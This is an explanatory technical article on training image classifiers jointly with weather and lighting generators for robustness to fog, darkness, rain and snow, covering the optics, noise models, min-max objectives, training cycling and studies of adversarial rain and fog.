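# Joint adversarial training of a classifier and a generator for robustness to poor lighting and weather

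## Why do darkness and bad weather defeat an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a photograph a label such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Cars, robots and surveillance cameras use classifiers, as well as detectors, which also draw a box around each object, and segmenters, which label every pixel. Engineers train most of these networks on photographs taken on clear days. The networks make more errors in low light, rain, fog, snow or dust, and accident investigators have examined such errors after crashes in low visibility.

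Joint adversarial training is one proposed remedy. A second network, the generator, alters the training photographs to resemble the conditions the classifier handles worst, and the classifier learns to label the altered photographs correctly. This can correct errors that occur because dark or bad-weather images are unfamiliar to the classifier, but it can't recover information that the darkness or weather has removed from the image.

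### Training on the average

A classifier contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, w. For an image x with correct label y, a loss function ℓ(x, y; w) measures how bad the network's output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label: about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the data distribution D, which Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write as

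min over w of E₍x,y₎∼D [ ℓ(x, y; w) ].

In practice a computer averages over a few labelled images at a time and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the result.

An average weights each condition by its share of the data, and for bad weather that share can be tiny. BDD100K, a large American collection of driving scenes, has about 10,000 images with a label for every pixel. In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) found fewer than 100 rainy and fewer than 20 foggy images among them. Failing on every foggy image would raise a network's overall error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

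The resulting problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets in use. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on five detectors. They trained each on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested it, without further adjustment, on real photographs from ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their score, mAP50, counts a detection as correct when its label is right and its box overlaps the true one by at least half. It fell by 50 to 63 percent at night, 19 to 35 percent in rain, 16 to 24 percent in snow and at most 3 percent in fog.

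Mahin and colleagues attribute these drops to the environment alone, but their design does not support that conclusion. The clear-weather baseline comes from one dataset and the bad-weather scores from another, so differences in camera, location and labelling may also contribute. The score also weights cars, buses, trucks and people equally, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. At night, car detection fell by 22 to 34 percent and truck detection by 73 to 91 percent. Night is still the worst condition for all five detectors in all four classes, so that finding is more reliable than the exact figures.

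### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light. They remove part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they send daylight from elsewhere into the same line of sight. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard optical model of daytime fog, which applies to each pixel separately:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

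Here I is the colour the camera records and J the colour it would record in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, in effect the colour of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the object's distance in metres, and β, the attenuation coefficient, is larger in thicker fog.

If β = 0.03 per metre and an object is 50 metres away, then βd = 1.5 and t is about 0.22. Suppose a dark car has brightness 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the road beside it 0.5 and the fog 0.8. Through the fog, the car appears at 0.67 and the road at 0.73. The term A·(1 − t) is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.07. The same fog leaves 74 percent of the contrast at 10 metres, 22 percent at 50 metres and 5 percent at 100 metres. Because the effect varies with distance, a uniform grey veil over the whole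 picture imitates fog poorly.

Visibility in metres is more intuitive, though its definition varies. Sakaridis and colleagues define it as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or 2.996/β, which is 100 metres in the example. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, use a threshold of 0.02, or 3.912/β, so the same fog has a visibility of 130 metres.

They applied the equation to 1,000 photographs at eight levels of visibility, from 250 metres down to 1.95. Five small vision-language models, networks that answer questions about images, then chose the name of a marked object from four options. Accuracy stayed near its clear-air value down to 62.5 metres and then fell to chance, with the halfway point at 12 to 16 metres. These distances depend on an estimated depth map whose scale nobody has checked. In four of the five models, confidence hardly fell with accuracy,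 and it still averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 at 1.95 metres, where accuracy was at chance. A car that used this confidence to decide when to slow down would get little warning.

This cliff probably explains most of the difference between two results. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost almost nothing in real fog, but in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector trained on clear images dropped from a score of 0.567 in clear sky to 0.022 in heavy simulated fog. Transmission depends on β times d, so a detector can stay short of the cliff when the fog is thin and the cars are near, but thick fog and a small, distant target put it far beyond. A small sample may also have contributed, because the foggy part of ACDC has only 23 buses, and bus scores there were higher than in clear weather.

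The equation assumes that the fog is uniform and that A is constant across the image, which generally holds only by day. At night, street lamps and headlamps light the fog unevenly. Assion and colleagues add that such simulations miss the halos around light sources.

### Low light

Photons arrive at a camera's pixels at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies between exposures with variance N and standard deviation √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. Noise is therefore 1 percent of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10 percent at 100 photons. The ratio grows only with the square root of exposure time, as *Enabling Fast and Accurate Neutral Atom Readout through Image Denoising* (2025) explains for cameras that photograph single atoms. A longer exposure also blurs images taken from a moving car.

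The camera's electronics also add noise. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), a study of person detection in low light, models the total noise as photon noise plus Gaussian readout noise. If the readout noise has a standard deviation of σ electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes N/√(N + σ²). When N is far below σ², the square-root rule no longer applies, and halving the light halves the ratio.

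A network can learn to cope with low light only up to a point, because no later processing can restore information that the sensor never recorded. Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, estimated this limit for one simple task. They simulated photon noise on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and computed how much information about the correct label each noisy frame still carried. That information fell rapidly below 10,000 to 100,000 photons per frame, or roughly 13 to 130 photons per pixel for these 784-pixel images. The accuracy of a convolutional network, the standard design for images, fell with it. The network had trained on the noisy frames, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the loss.

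Fog also weakens the scene's signal relative to the camera's noise. Anyone who knows t and A can solve the fog equation for J, but this requires dividing by t, which multiplies the noise by 4.5 in the example above and by 20 at 100 metres.

In low light, ordinary classifiers have to work with weaker image features and with images unlike those they were trained on. *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection* (2024) tested networks trained on normal photographs on low-light versions of the same image collection. Scores fell by about 0.1 for convolutional networks and about 0.06 for transformers, a newer design. The paper attributes the drop to both problems, but its experiment does not separate them.

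Simulated night photographs also need the right noise. Darkening a daytime photograph is not enough because the noise of daylight remains, an objection that *3L-D* (2026) raises against an older dataset made with retouching software. A better method, which *Making the Discrete Continuous* follows, converts the raw sensor data to electron counts and thins those out at random, so that the noise matches the new light level.

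### Rain, snow and dust

No single equation describes rain. Assion and colleagues built separate simulations of falling streaks, drops on the lens, reflections from a wet road, puddles and an overcast sky. Streaks cover the scene with thin lines that change from frame to frame. A drop on the lens distorts one patch of the image for as long as it stays there, and a wet road can show a second, inverted set of headlamps. Snow hides objects as it falls and covers signs and lane markings once it settles, so clearing the air would not make the markings visible again. Airborne dust behaves roughly like fog with a brown A, and it also dirties the lens.

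### Two meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robust" for two properties that need not go together. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define both for a classifier f. Corruption robustness is an average,

E over c∼C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the probability of a correct label after a corruption c, drawn from a set C at roughly its real-world frequency. Fog, noise and blur are corruptions: they change the image and leave its correct label alone. Adversarial robustness is a worst case,

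min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

in which an adversary picks a change δ to the pixels, tailored to the classifier and smaller than a budget b. Such a norm-bounded perturbation can be invisible to a person and still flip the label. A network can withstand random noise and remain open to attacks of this kind, as earlier work in the survey by *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) had proved.

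Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure corruption robustness. They used software to apply 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. A model's score for one type is its total error over the five levels divided by that of AlexNet, an early network. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over the 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions.

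All the weather in ImageNet-C is simulated. Its weather group covers snow, frost, fog and brightness, but not rain, dust or night scenes. The fog is drawn by an algorithm that generates random cloud-like patterns and ignores distance. Fauzan and Surya matched the five fog levels to physical fog with the same loss of contrast, and estimated median visibilities of 110 metres for the mildest level and 55 metres for the most severe. At every level, all five of their models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clean images. A good score on ImageNet-C fog is therefore weak evidence about dense fog on a road. Older classifiers do much worse on ImageNet-C as a whole. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classifies about 76 percent of clean ImageNet images correctly, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues measured 39.2 percent on the corrupted ones in *A simple way to make neural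 networks robust against diverse image corruptions*.

### Why a pixel budget does not describe weather

The established defence against norm-bounded perturbations is adversarial training. It replaces the average loss with the average of the worst loss within reach of each image:

min over w of E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) ].

Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. The computer holds the weights fixed while it changes each image's pixels to raise the loss, and it shrinks the change δ whenever it exceeds the limit ε. It then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. If ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

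Weather can change pixels by more than such a budget allows. In the fog example, the dark car went from 0.20 to 0.67, a change of 119 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, where a typical budget might be 8. Raising ε to 119 levels does not help, because an adversary could then lift every black pixel to 0.47 and lower every white one to 0.53, turning any photograph into an almost even grey with no correct label left to learn. The budget also lets each of the roughly 150,000 values in a small colour image change independently, whereas uniform fog over a known scene depends only on β and the colour A, and changes each pixel according to its distance.

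Experiments show that robustness to norm-bounded perturbations does not bring robustness to corruptions such as fog, at least on large images. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with norm-bounded adversarial training scored 29.1 percent on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary network, and a larger ResNet-152 also lost ten points. Fog and low contrast were among the types that suffered most. But Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported gains from a related defence on a version of the benchmark with much smaller images, and a variant of adversarial training that uses one perturbation for all images raised AlexNet's score from 21.1 to 22.2 percent. None of these adversaries could produce fog. Robey and colleagues keep the min-max formula but let the adversary control the weather instead of the pixels, which requires a generator that can turn a clear photograph into a foggy or snowy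 one.

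## How are a classifier and a generator trained against each other?

A generator is a function G(x, z) that takes a clear photograph x and a condition code z and returns the same scene under the conditions z describes. The code is a short list of numbers that sets how the weather or lighting looks. The fog equation is a simple generator whose code can be a single number, the transmission t. Generators that learn snow or darkness from photographs have longer codes. Those of Robey and colleagues take eight numbers, each between 0 and 1.

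### The objective

Training a classifier against such a generator means solving

min over θ of E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over z ∈ Z of L( f_θ(G(x, z)), y ) ].

f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, L is the loss, Z is the set of permitted condition codes, and E averages over the labelled images in D. The inner maximum picks the hardest permitted condition for each image, and the outer minimum picks the weights with the lowest average loss under those conditions. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. If G adds z to the pixels and Z contains only small changes, the formula becomes ordinary adversarial training, which Robey and colleagues treat as a special case.

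A generator can also be a network whose own weights, φ, change during training. The adversary then chooses φ, and z is only a random input that provides variety:

min over θ of max over φ of E [ L( f_θ(G_φ(x, z)), y ) ].

Adversarial Noise Training, the method of Rusak and colleagues, has this form, but its generator produces noise instead of weather. The maximum is now outside the average, because the same generator weights are used for every image. This adversary is at most as strong as one that chooses separately for each image from the same options, because the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the separate maxima.

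In both formulas the two sides push a single number in opposite directions. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

### Taking turns

No known method solves these problems exactly for neural networks, so training alternates between the two sides, as it does against norm-bounded perturbations. For a generator with weights of its own, one round looks like this:

```
repeat:
    take a batch of labelled images (x, y) and random codes z

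    generator's turn (θ stays fixed):
        φ ← φ + α · gradient over φ of L(f_θ(G_φ(x, z)), y)
        pull φ, or the change it makes to the image, back within its limit

    classifier's turn (φ stays fixed):
        θ ← θ − η · gradient over θ of
            [ L(f_θ(G_φ(x, z)), y) + λ · L(f_θ(x), y) ]
```

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α and η set the size of each step. The generator's weights move up the gradient and the classifier's move down it. The last term, which Robey and colleagues include in their algorithms, is the loss on the unaltered photographs, multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1.

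On the generator's turn, the computer traces the loss back through the classifier to the altered image and then through the generator to φ, so each step must be differentiable. In the fog equation, the last step uses the derivative of the recorded colour with respect to t, which is J − A. For a dark object with J = 0.2 in white fog with A = 1, the derivative is −0.8, so lowering t by 0.1 brightens the object by 0.08. If a brighter object has a higher loss, the gradient step lowers t and thickens the fog. A weather simulator without usable gradients can still serve as an adversary if the program draws several codes at random and keeps the one with the highest loss, as one of the algorithms of Robey and colleagues does.

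### What the adversary can change

Methods differ in what they update during the adversary's step. Some update a generator that keeps its weights from one batch to the next, so its later images depend on everything that has raised the classifier's loss so far. The noise generator of Rusak and colleagues works this way. It turns random numbers into a noise pattern, which the program scales to a set size and adds to the photograph. The generator never receives the photograph, so it can't fit the noise to a particular image.

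Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, reset the network for every image. They begin with a network that already reproduces or sharpens photographs. For each training image, they search for a small offset δ to that network's weights that raises the classifier's loss, and the next image starts again from the original weights. The offset has to satisfy

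max over layers i of ‖δᵢ‖ / ‖φᵢ‖ ≤ ν.

With the paper's setting of ν = 0.015, each layer's weights can change by at most 1.5 percent of their norm. The altered images have shifted colours and, with some networks, less fine detail, but few of them look like the effects of real weather.

Robey and colleagues first train the generator on photographs taken in good and bad conditions. They then fix its weights and search only for the condition code that is hardest for the classifier. They leave training the generator and the classifier at the same time to future work.

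Joint adversarial training requires the generator's weights to be trained against the classifier. A generator that is kept from one image to the next clearly qualifies. A network that starts afresh for every image barely qualifies, since nothing it learns from one image carries over to the next. Searching the codes of a frozen generator is fixed-generator search, not joint training, because the weights do not change. In practice, frozen generators and networks with trainable weights differ in the range of images they can produce. A frozen snow generator can make only the kinds of snow it learned from its training photographs, whereas a network with trainable weights can make corruptions that no one planned for, including useless ones.

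### The difference from a GAN

Joint adversarial training resembles a generative adversarial network, or GAN, but the second network has a different job. A GAN's generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Liu and Hsieh, in *Rob-GAN*, give the usual objective:

min over G of max over D of E [ log D(x) ] + E [ log(1 − D(G(z))) ].

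The GAN formula contains no scene label, so a foggy photograph of a stop sign and a clear one of a cat both count as real, even if the sign is unreadable. The GAN generator's loss is low when its images pass for photographs. In joint adversarial training, the second network is a classifier that labels what is in the scene, and the generator's score rises when that label is wrong, even if the image looks like static. The purpose of joint training is to obtain the classifier, whereas people usually train a GAN for its generator.

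Rob-GAN combines a generator, a discriminator and a separate attack algorithm. The attack algorithm, rather than the generator, attacks the classifier by making norm-bounded changes to the real photographs. The discriminator has two outputs, one for whether an image is real and one for its class. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator labels as real and assigns to the correct class, so the two networks have the same goal for the class label. The generated images then serve as extra training data.

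Liu and Hsieh tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under pixel attacks of about five grey levels, Rob-GAN classified 57.4 percent correctly, compared with 53.7 percent for ordinary adversarial training, and both scored about 81 percent on clean images. This is evidence that generated images can help against pixel attacks, but it has little relevance to generators that try to make the classifier fail.

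A generator can also be trained against both a discriminator and a classifier. Baek, Park and Kim (2019), in *Data Augmentation Using Adversarial Training for Construction-Equipment Classification*, alternated between the two, using a classifier that recognises excavators. The discriminator keeps the images close to real photographs. The generator is also trained to make the classifier output 0.8 instead of 1 for an excavator, and 0.2 instead of 0 for any other machine, so its images make the classifier less certain but not necessarily wrong. *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* (2020) adds a domain classifier, which learns to tell which collection of images a picture came from, and trains the generator against it to produce pictures unlike any of those collections.

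### A worked example of cycling

To see what can go wrong, suppose a classifier has only one adjustable number, a brightness threshold, and labels an image patch "object" if the patch's brightness is below it. In clear air, the object has brightness 0.2 and the background 0.8, so training puts the threshold halfway between them, at 0.5.

The adversary controls white fog (A = 1) and can choose any transmission t from 0.4 (thick fog) to 1 (clear air), the same for every patch. A patch of brightness J then appears at 1 − (1 − J)t. In the thickest fog, the object's brightness rises to 0.68 and the background's to 0.92. The object is then above the threshold, so the classifier misses it. Retraining the classifier on the foggy patches alone moves its threshold to 0.80.

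| Round | Hardest condition for the old threshold | Object | Background | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (training on clear air) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | fog, t = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 2 | clear air, t = 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | fog, t = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.80 equals the brightness of the clear background. The slightest camera noise would make the classifier label about half of the clear background patches as objects, so clear air is now the hardest condition. Retraining on clear air moves the threshold back to 0.50, and the cycle repeats. Neither the classifier nor the generator makes progress, even though each update is the best possible response to the other's last one.

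If the classifier trains on both conditions together, the threshold has to lie between 0.68 and 0.80, and the midpoint is 0.74. This value also works for every level of fog in between, because the object never gets brighter than 0.68 and the background never gets darker than 0.80. But it leaves less safety margin than a threshold of 0.50 in clear conditions. With camera noise of standard deviation 0.03, it mislabels about 2 percent of clear background patches, while 0.50 mislabels practically none.

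The cycle arises because retraining on the latest weather solves an easier problem than the one a car faces. A classifier that could adjust its threshold after seeing the weather would always have a margin of at least 0.12, while one with a single threshold for all weather can guarantee only 0.06.

An adversary that chooses conditions separately for each patch does not cycle in this example. It puts the object in thick fog and leaves the background in clear air, the hardest condition for each. The classifier then receives 0.68 and 0.80 and moves to 0.74, where the same conditions are still the hardest. Neither side can improve by changing only its own move, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

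### Keeping clean and earlier images

The obvious way to guard against cycling is to keep training the classifier on conditions that the adversary no longer generates. Clean photographs matter most because the classifier will always have to handle clear air, and the λ term in the pseudocode keeps them in training. Rusak and colleagues mix clean images into every batch and replay noise from earlier versions of their generator.

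Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, base their version on fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Their adversary looks for one pixel pattern that causes errors when added to every image, much as one fog covers every patch in the example. They store every pattern they have found and train the classifier on the whole collection, giving the most weight to clean images, whereas standard adversarial training uses only the latest changes. The patterns need little storage because each takes up no more space than one image.

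On CIFAR-10, their classifier resisted new patterns better than one with standard adversarial training and lost less accuracy on clean images. The two differed in memory, but also in the changes they trained on. The standard version used changes tailored to each image, because finding a new shared pattern for every batch would have taken too long. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the memory of old patterns.

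Baek and colleagues tested a form of memory more directly. They kept a copy of the generator, the "assistant", from the moment at which the classifier had reached its best validation accuracy, and trained on images from both generators. With 120 training images, they compared training with and without the assistant over 50 runs each:

| Image size (pixels) | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
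| 32 × 32 | 68.92% | 69.06% |
| 64 × 64 | 70.69% | 71.65% |
| 128 × 128 | 71.40% | 71.41% |

Only the difference at 64 × 64 is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The scores are also the best each run reached on the validation images, which the method had already used to select the assistant. The results therefore only weakly support keeping an old generator, although the method keeps just one saved copy, much less than the full history used in fictitious play.

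### How much the adversary may change

Memory helps only if some classifier can handle all the permitted conditions at once. In the threshold example, the fogged object becomes as bright as the clear background (0.80) when t falls to 0.25. In the earlier fog, with β = 0.03 per metre, that happens at 46 metres. Thicker fog at that distance makes the object brighter than the clear background, so no single threshold can separate object from background in both clear air and that fog.

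The adversary that chooses t for each patch also causes cycling if it is allowed to lower t to 0.2. The fogged object then appears at 0.84 and the clear background at 0.80, so the classifier's best reply is to reverse its rule and label the brighter patches "object". The adversary responds by fogging the background instead, so that the object appears at 0.20 and the background at 0.96. The classifier's best reply is then the original rule, and the cycle repeats.

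Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that the same thing can happen in ordinary adversarial training. Their classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds the results. Each feature averages μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the adversary can shift it by up to ε. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If the feature has a positive weight, the adversary shifts its average in the positive class from 0.1 to −0.2, and the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the average from 0.1 to 0.4 instead, and the weight becomes positive again. If μ were 0.5, the same adversary could only reduce the average to 0.2, and the weight would stay positive.

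Balcan and colleagues show that the weights never settle when enough of the features are weak in this sense and training penalises large weights strongly enough. An equilibrium still exists, in which the classifier ignores every feature whose average the adversary can reverse. Training can reach such a classifier another way if the classifier is linear, because the worst perturbation then has an exact formula. Putting this formula into the loss before minimising it accounts for the adversary's reply in advance. The equivalent in the threshold example is to minimise the worst error over all permitted fogs directly, which gives 0.74 without cycling. No such formula is available for a generator with many weights. The proof assumes exact best replies and norm-bounded perturbations, so it shows that cycling is possible but not how often weather generators cause it.

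A classifier that compares each patch with its surroundings can tolerate a wider range of fog than a single threshold, which fails below t = 0.25. It could still find the object at t = 0.2, because the object is always darker than the background in the same fog, and at t = 0.2 the difference is 0.12. Only much thicker fog would shrink the difference enough for camera noise to hide it.

Calian and colleagues give conditions under which an idealised version of their method would succeed. The permitted changes must cover every corruption that occurs in use, none of them may alter the correct label, and some classifier in the chosen family must label all the results correctly. If these conditions hold and the search always finds the worst case, the error on real corruptions falls to zero as the training data grows. If the limit on the changes is too tight, they miss some corruptions, and if it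 is too loose, the other two conditions fail. For example, if the offset could cancel the network's weights completely, a simple network would output a blank image with no information about the label. Nobody can check all these conditions for real weather, so in practice researchers choose the limit by experiment.

### Collapse and convergence

A generator's output can also shrink to a single condition. While the classifier stays fixed, the generator can maximize the classifier's loss by producing the worst condition every time, because the average loss over several conditions can't exceed the loss at the worst one. The generator may then come to ignore its random input. In GANs, this is called mode collapse. Liu and Hsieh describe it in an earlier GAN with class labels, whose generator often ignored the random numbers and produced fixed images for each label.

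In joint adversarial training, cycling is more likely when the generator collapses to a single condition. If it produces only dense fog, the classifier trains on that alone and gets worse at other conditions. The generator then switches to one of those, and the classifier trains on that instead. A generator can also get stuck on a condition that is no longer the hardest, so Rusak and colleagues periodically replace theirs with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier.

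There is little theoretical assurance that the alternating updates will converge. The best-understood games are convex-concave, meaning that the loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the classifier's weights and dome-shaped as a function of the adversary's choice. If the permitted ranges are also closed and bounded, such a game has an equilibrium, and the average play of some simple methods approaches it. Neural networks, however, have loss surfaces with many dips and peaks. Robey and colleagues call their problem nonconvex-nonconcave and accept a locally optimal solution, while *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) warns that adversarial training may cycle indefinitely in games of this kind.

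Gradient updates can fail to converge even in a convex-concave game. Suppose the loss is θ·φ, where θ and φ are single numbers, and each gradient step changes θ to lower the loss or φ to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0. Updating both at the same time with step size η multiplies the squared distance from (θ, φ) to the equilibrium by 1 + η² each round. Updating them in turn with small steps makes (θ, φ) circle the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance.

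A steady training loss is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since it may only mean that the generator is stuck. A better test is to freeze the trained classifier and train a new generator against it. Rusak and colleagues do this with a noise generator. They train it until it stops improving, then measure how much of its noise the classifier can withstand.

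## What keeps the generated images realistic and correctly labelled?

The easiest way for a generator to raise a classifier's loss is to destroy the evidence for the label. It can paint over a stop sign, or change the 3 on a speed-limit sign to an 8. Either image keeps its old label because nobody relabels the generator's output. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) note in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* that a generator trained to mislead a steering network might produce blank images, since those can change the steering angle as much as fog does.

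The two failures cause different errors in the classifier. If a sign now reads 80 but its label is still "30", the loss is high when the classifier reads it correctly, so training pushes the classifier to misread real 80 signs. A blank image contains no evidence, so the classifier can only learn which labels tend to accompany blanks. If it labels blanks "other sign", the generator can raise the loss by blanking stop signs, and the classifier then learns to label blanks "stop sign". A car with that classifier might brake for an empty patch of fog. The generator then switches to blanking the other signs, and training cycles as in the threshold example.

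Researchers therefore restrict what the generator can do. Each restriction admits some useless images and excludes some real weather.

### Pixel limits and perceptual distance

As in the earlier fog example, a pixel budget large enough to allow weather effects also lets the generator erase the scene. The fog images of Machiraju and Balasubramanian differ from the clear originals by a mean squared error of about 3,000, which corresponds to a typical difference of 55 grey levels per pixel.

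A perceptual distance compares local patterns instead of separate pixels. Structural similarity, a simple version, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results, so identical images score 1. The same fog images scored about 0.52. Machiraju and Balasubramanian used this score only to describe their images. It would make a poor limit because any limit loose enough to allow the fog would also allow the generator to erase a pedestrian. A pedestrian who fills 1 percent of the picture affects roughly 1 percent of the windows, so erasing them lowers the average by only about 0.01.

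They also propose a better criterion, "task-perceptual similarity", which an altered image meets if a person would give the same answer for the task as for the original, such as the same steering angle. This is what label preservation should mean, but no formula computes it, and their training loss does not measure it.

### Adversarial rain

A rendering model is a tighter restriction because it can produce only the effects that its designers built in. Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, built one for rain streaks. It works as follows:

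1. The program makes a dark image with random bright dots, each with a value between 0.7 and 1.0. The dots occupy at most 0.5 percent of the pixels, or 450 dots in an image of 300 by 300.
2. It shifts the dots along a line in small steps and adds up the shifted copies, because a falling drop blurs into a streak while the shutter is open. A weight on each copy sets the brightness of that part of the streak.
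3. It adds the streaks to the clear photograph.
4. It runs the classifier and traces the loss back to the dots, the shift and the weights. It then changes all three to raise the loss, within fixed limits.
5. After 20 rounds, it keeps the image with the highest loss.

This is a form of fixed-generator search, with the rain settings as the condition code. The code is long because each streak has its own brightness weights, and the search can tune hundreds of streaks separately.

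That freedom probably explains much of the attack's strength. Inception v3, a common ImageNet classifier, misclassified 45.5 percent of the images with ordinary simulated rain and 98.6 percent with adversarial rain covering the same area. On three classifiers that the search had not used, adversarial rain's advantage over ordinary rain shrank from 53 percentage points to between 8.5 and 18.5. Most of the effect therefore came from arranging the streaks to fool one network, not from rain that is hard for all of them. Zhai and colleagues did not match the brightness of the streaks, which may also account for part of the difference.

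The search also works on detectors, cutting one's score from 74.6 to 5.6 on KITTI, a set of driving scenes. The renderer leaves out scene lighting and the fog-like veil of distant rain, so these results cover only one of rain's effects.

The defence leaves the classifier alone and puts a second network in front of it to remove the rain. To train this deraining network, Zhai and colleagues blend several layers of adversarial rain in random proportions and add the blend to a clean or already rainy picture. They tested the result on ordinary simulated rain:

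| Images given to Inception v3 | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Clean | 95.9% |
| Rainy | 54.5% |
| Rain removed by PreNet, an existing deraining network | 82.4% |
| Rain removed by PreNet trained with adversarial rain | 85.6% |

Across four classifiers and two deraining networks, adversarial rain added 2.4 to 3.5 points, far less than deraining itself. Some of that gain may come from the variety of the rain rather than its difficulty. In a separate test of image quality, blends of ordinary rain gave PreNet about half the improvement that adversarial rain gave on one dataset, but made its results slightly worse on another. Zhai and colleagues report no defence results for detectors, or for classifiers facing adversarial rain.

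They also tried to reproduce the rain outdoors with a watering can and an electric fan, and a detector failed on the photograph they show. They show only one scene and no other spray for comparison, so the failure may not have depended on the chosen amount and direction of water.

### Overlays on the lens

*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) uses a much simpler model, which imitates rain, snow and hail on the camera lens by replacing selected pixels with pale ones. On the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a snowflake is one pixel, a hailstone is eight, and raindrops are small crosses, pairs and lines of pixels. The snow pattern replaces about 15 percent of all pixels and is densest across the middle of the picture, near the horizon.

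Each kind of weather has one mask, which is applied to every picture and does not depend on the classifier, so the masks are neither randomly varied nor chosen to be the worst case. The reported success rates range from 30 to 82.5 percent over three networks and 200 test pictures, but they count every misclassified picture, including those the network would have got wrong anyway. One of the three, a capsule network, mislabels about 20 percent of clean test pictures, so its 30 percent under the snow mask is a rise of only about 10 points. ResNet-32 misclassified 79.5 percent of pictures under the same mask, compared with about 8 percent of clean ones.

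The overlay reproduces very little of the effect of a wet lens. A real drop is out of focus and bends the light passing through it, whereas the mask only deletes pixels. Marchisio and colleagues suggest adding masked pictures to the training data but do not test this. A classifier trained on a single fixed mask might learn only to ignore those pixel positions.

### Adversarial fog for steering

A translation network learns how weather looks from photographs, so nobody has to model its physics. Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained one called CycleGAN on about 3,700 sunny and 3,700 foggy driving pictures, which came from different places. One generator turns sunny pictures foggy, and a second turns foggy pictures sunny. Two discriminators, one for each kind of weather, push the generators to produce images that look like real photographs.

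A further loss term, cycle consistency, penalises differences between a sunny picture and the version produced by translating it to fog and back. It discourages blank foggy images, because the second generator, which translates fog back to sun, cannot rebuild a road from one. This protection is weaker than it appears, because the second generator may be able to rebuild the road from traces too faint for a person to see.

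The discriminators do not ensure that a generated image still matches its label either, because, like a GAN's, they measure only whether the image looks real. The weather generators of Robey and colleagues, which also translate between unpaired photographs, have the same weakness.

To make the fog adversarial, Machiraju and Balasubramanian add a term for the steering network:

L = (1 − α)·L_CycleGAN + α·( m − |S(G(x)) − S(x)| ).

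S(x) is the steering angle the network outputs for picture x, G(x) is the foggy version of the picture, and m is the smallest deviation sought, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. The weight of the attack is α. The bracket equals 0.3 if fog changes the angle by 0.2 radians, and −1 if fog changes it by 1.5 radians.

The loss therefore keeps falling after the deviation passes m. Because m is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient and cannot limit the generator. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that image quality changed with m, but the formula does not explain this, so the cause may be chance or the point at which they stopped training. Replacing the bracket with the larger of itself and zero would stop the loss from falling once the deviation exceeds m.

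In practice, α does the work of a limit. At 0.2 the pictures stayed clear, while at 0.5 their quality collapsed.

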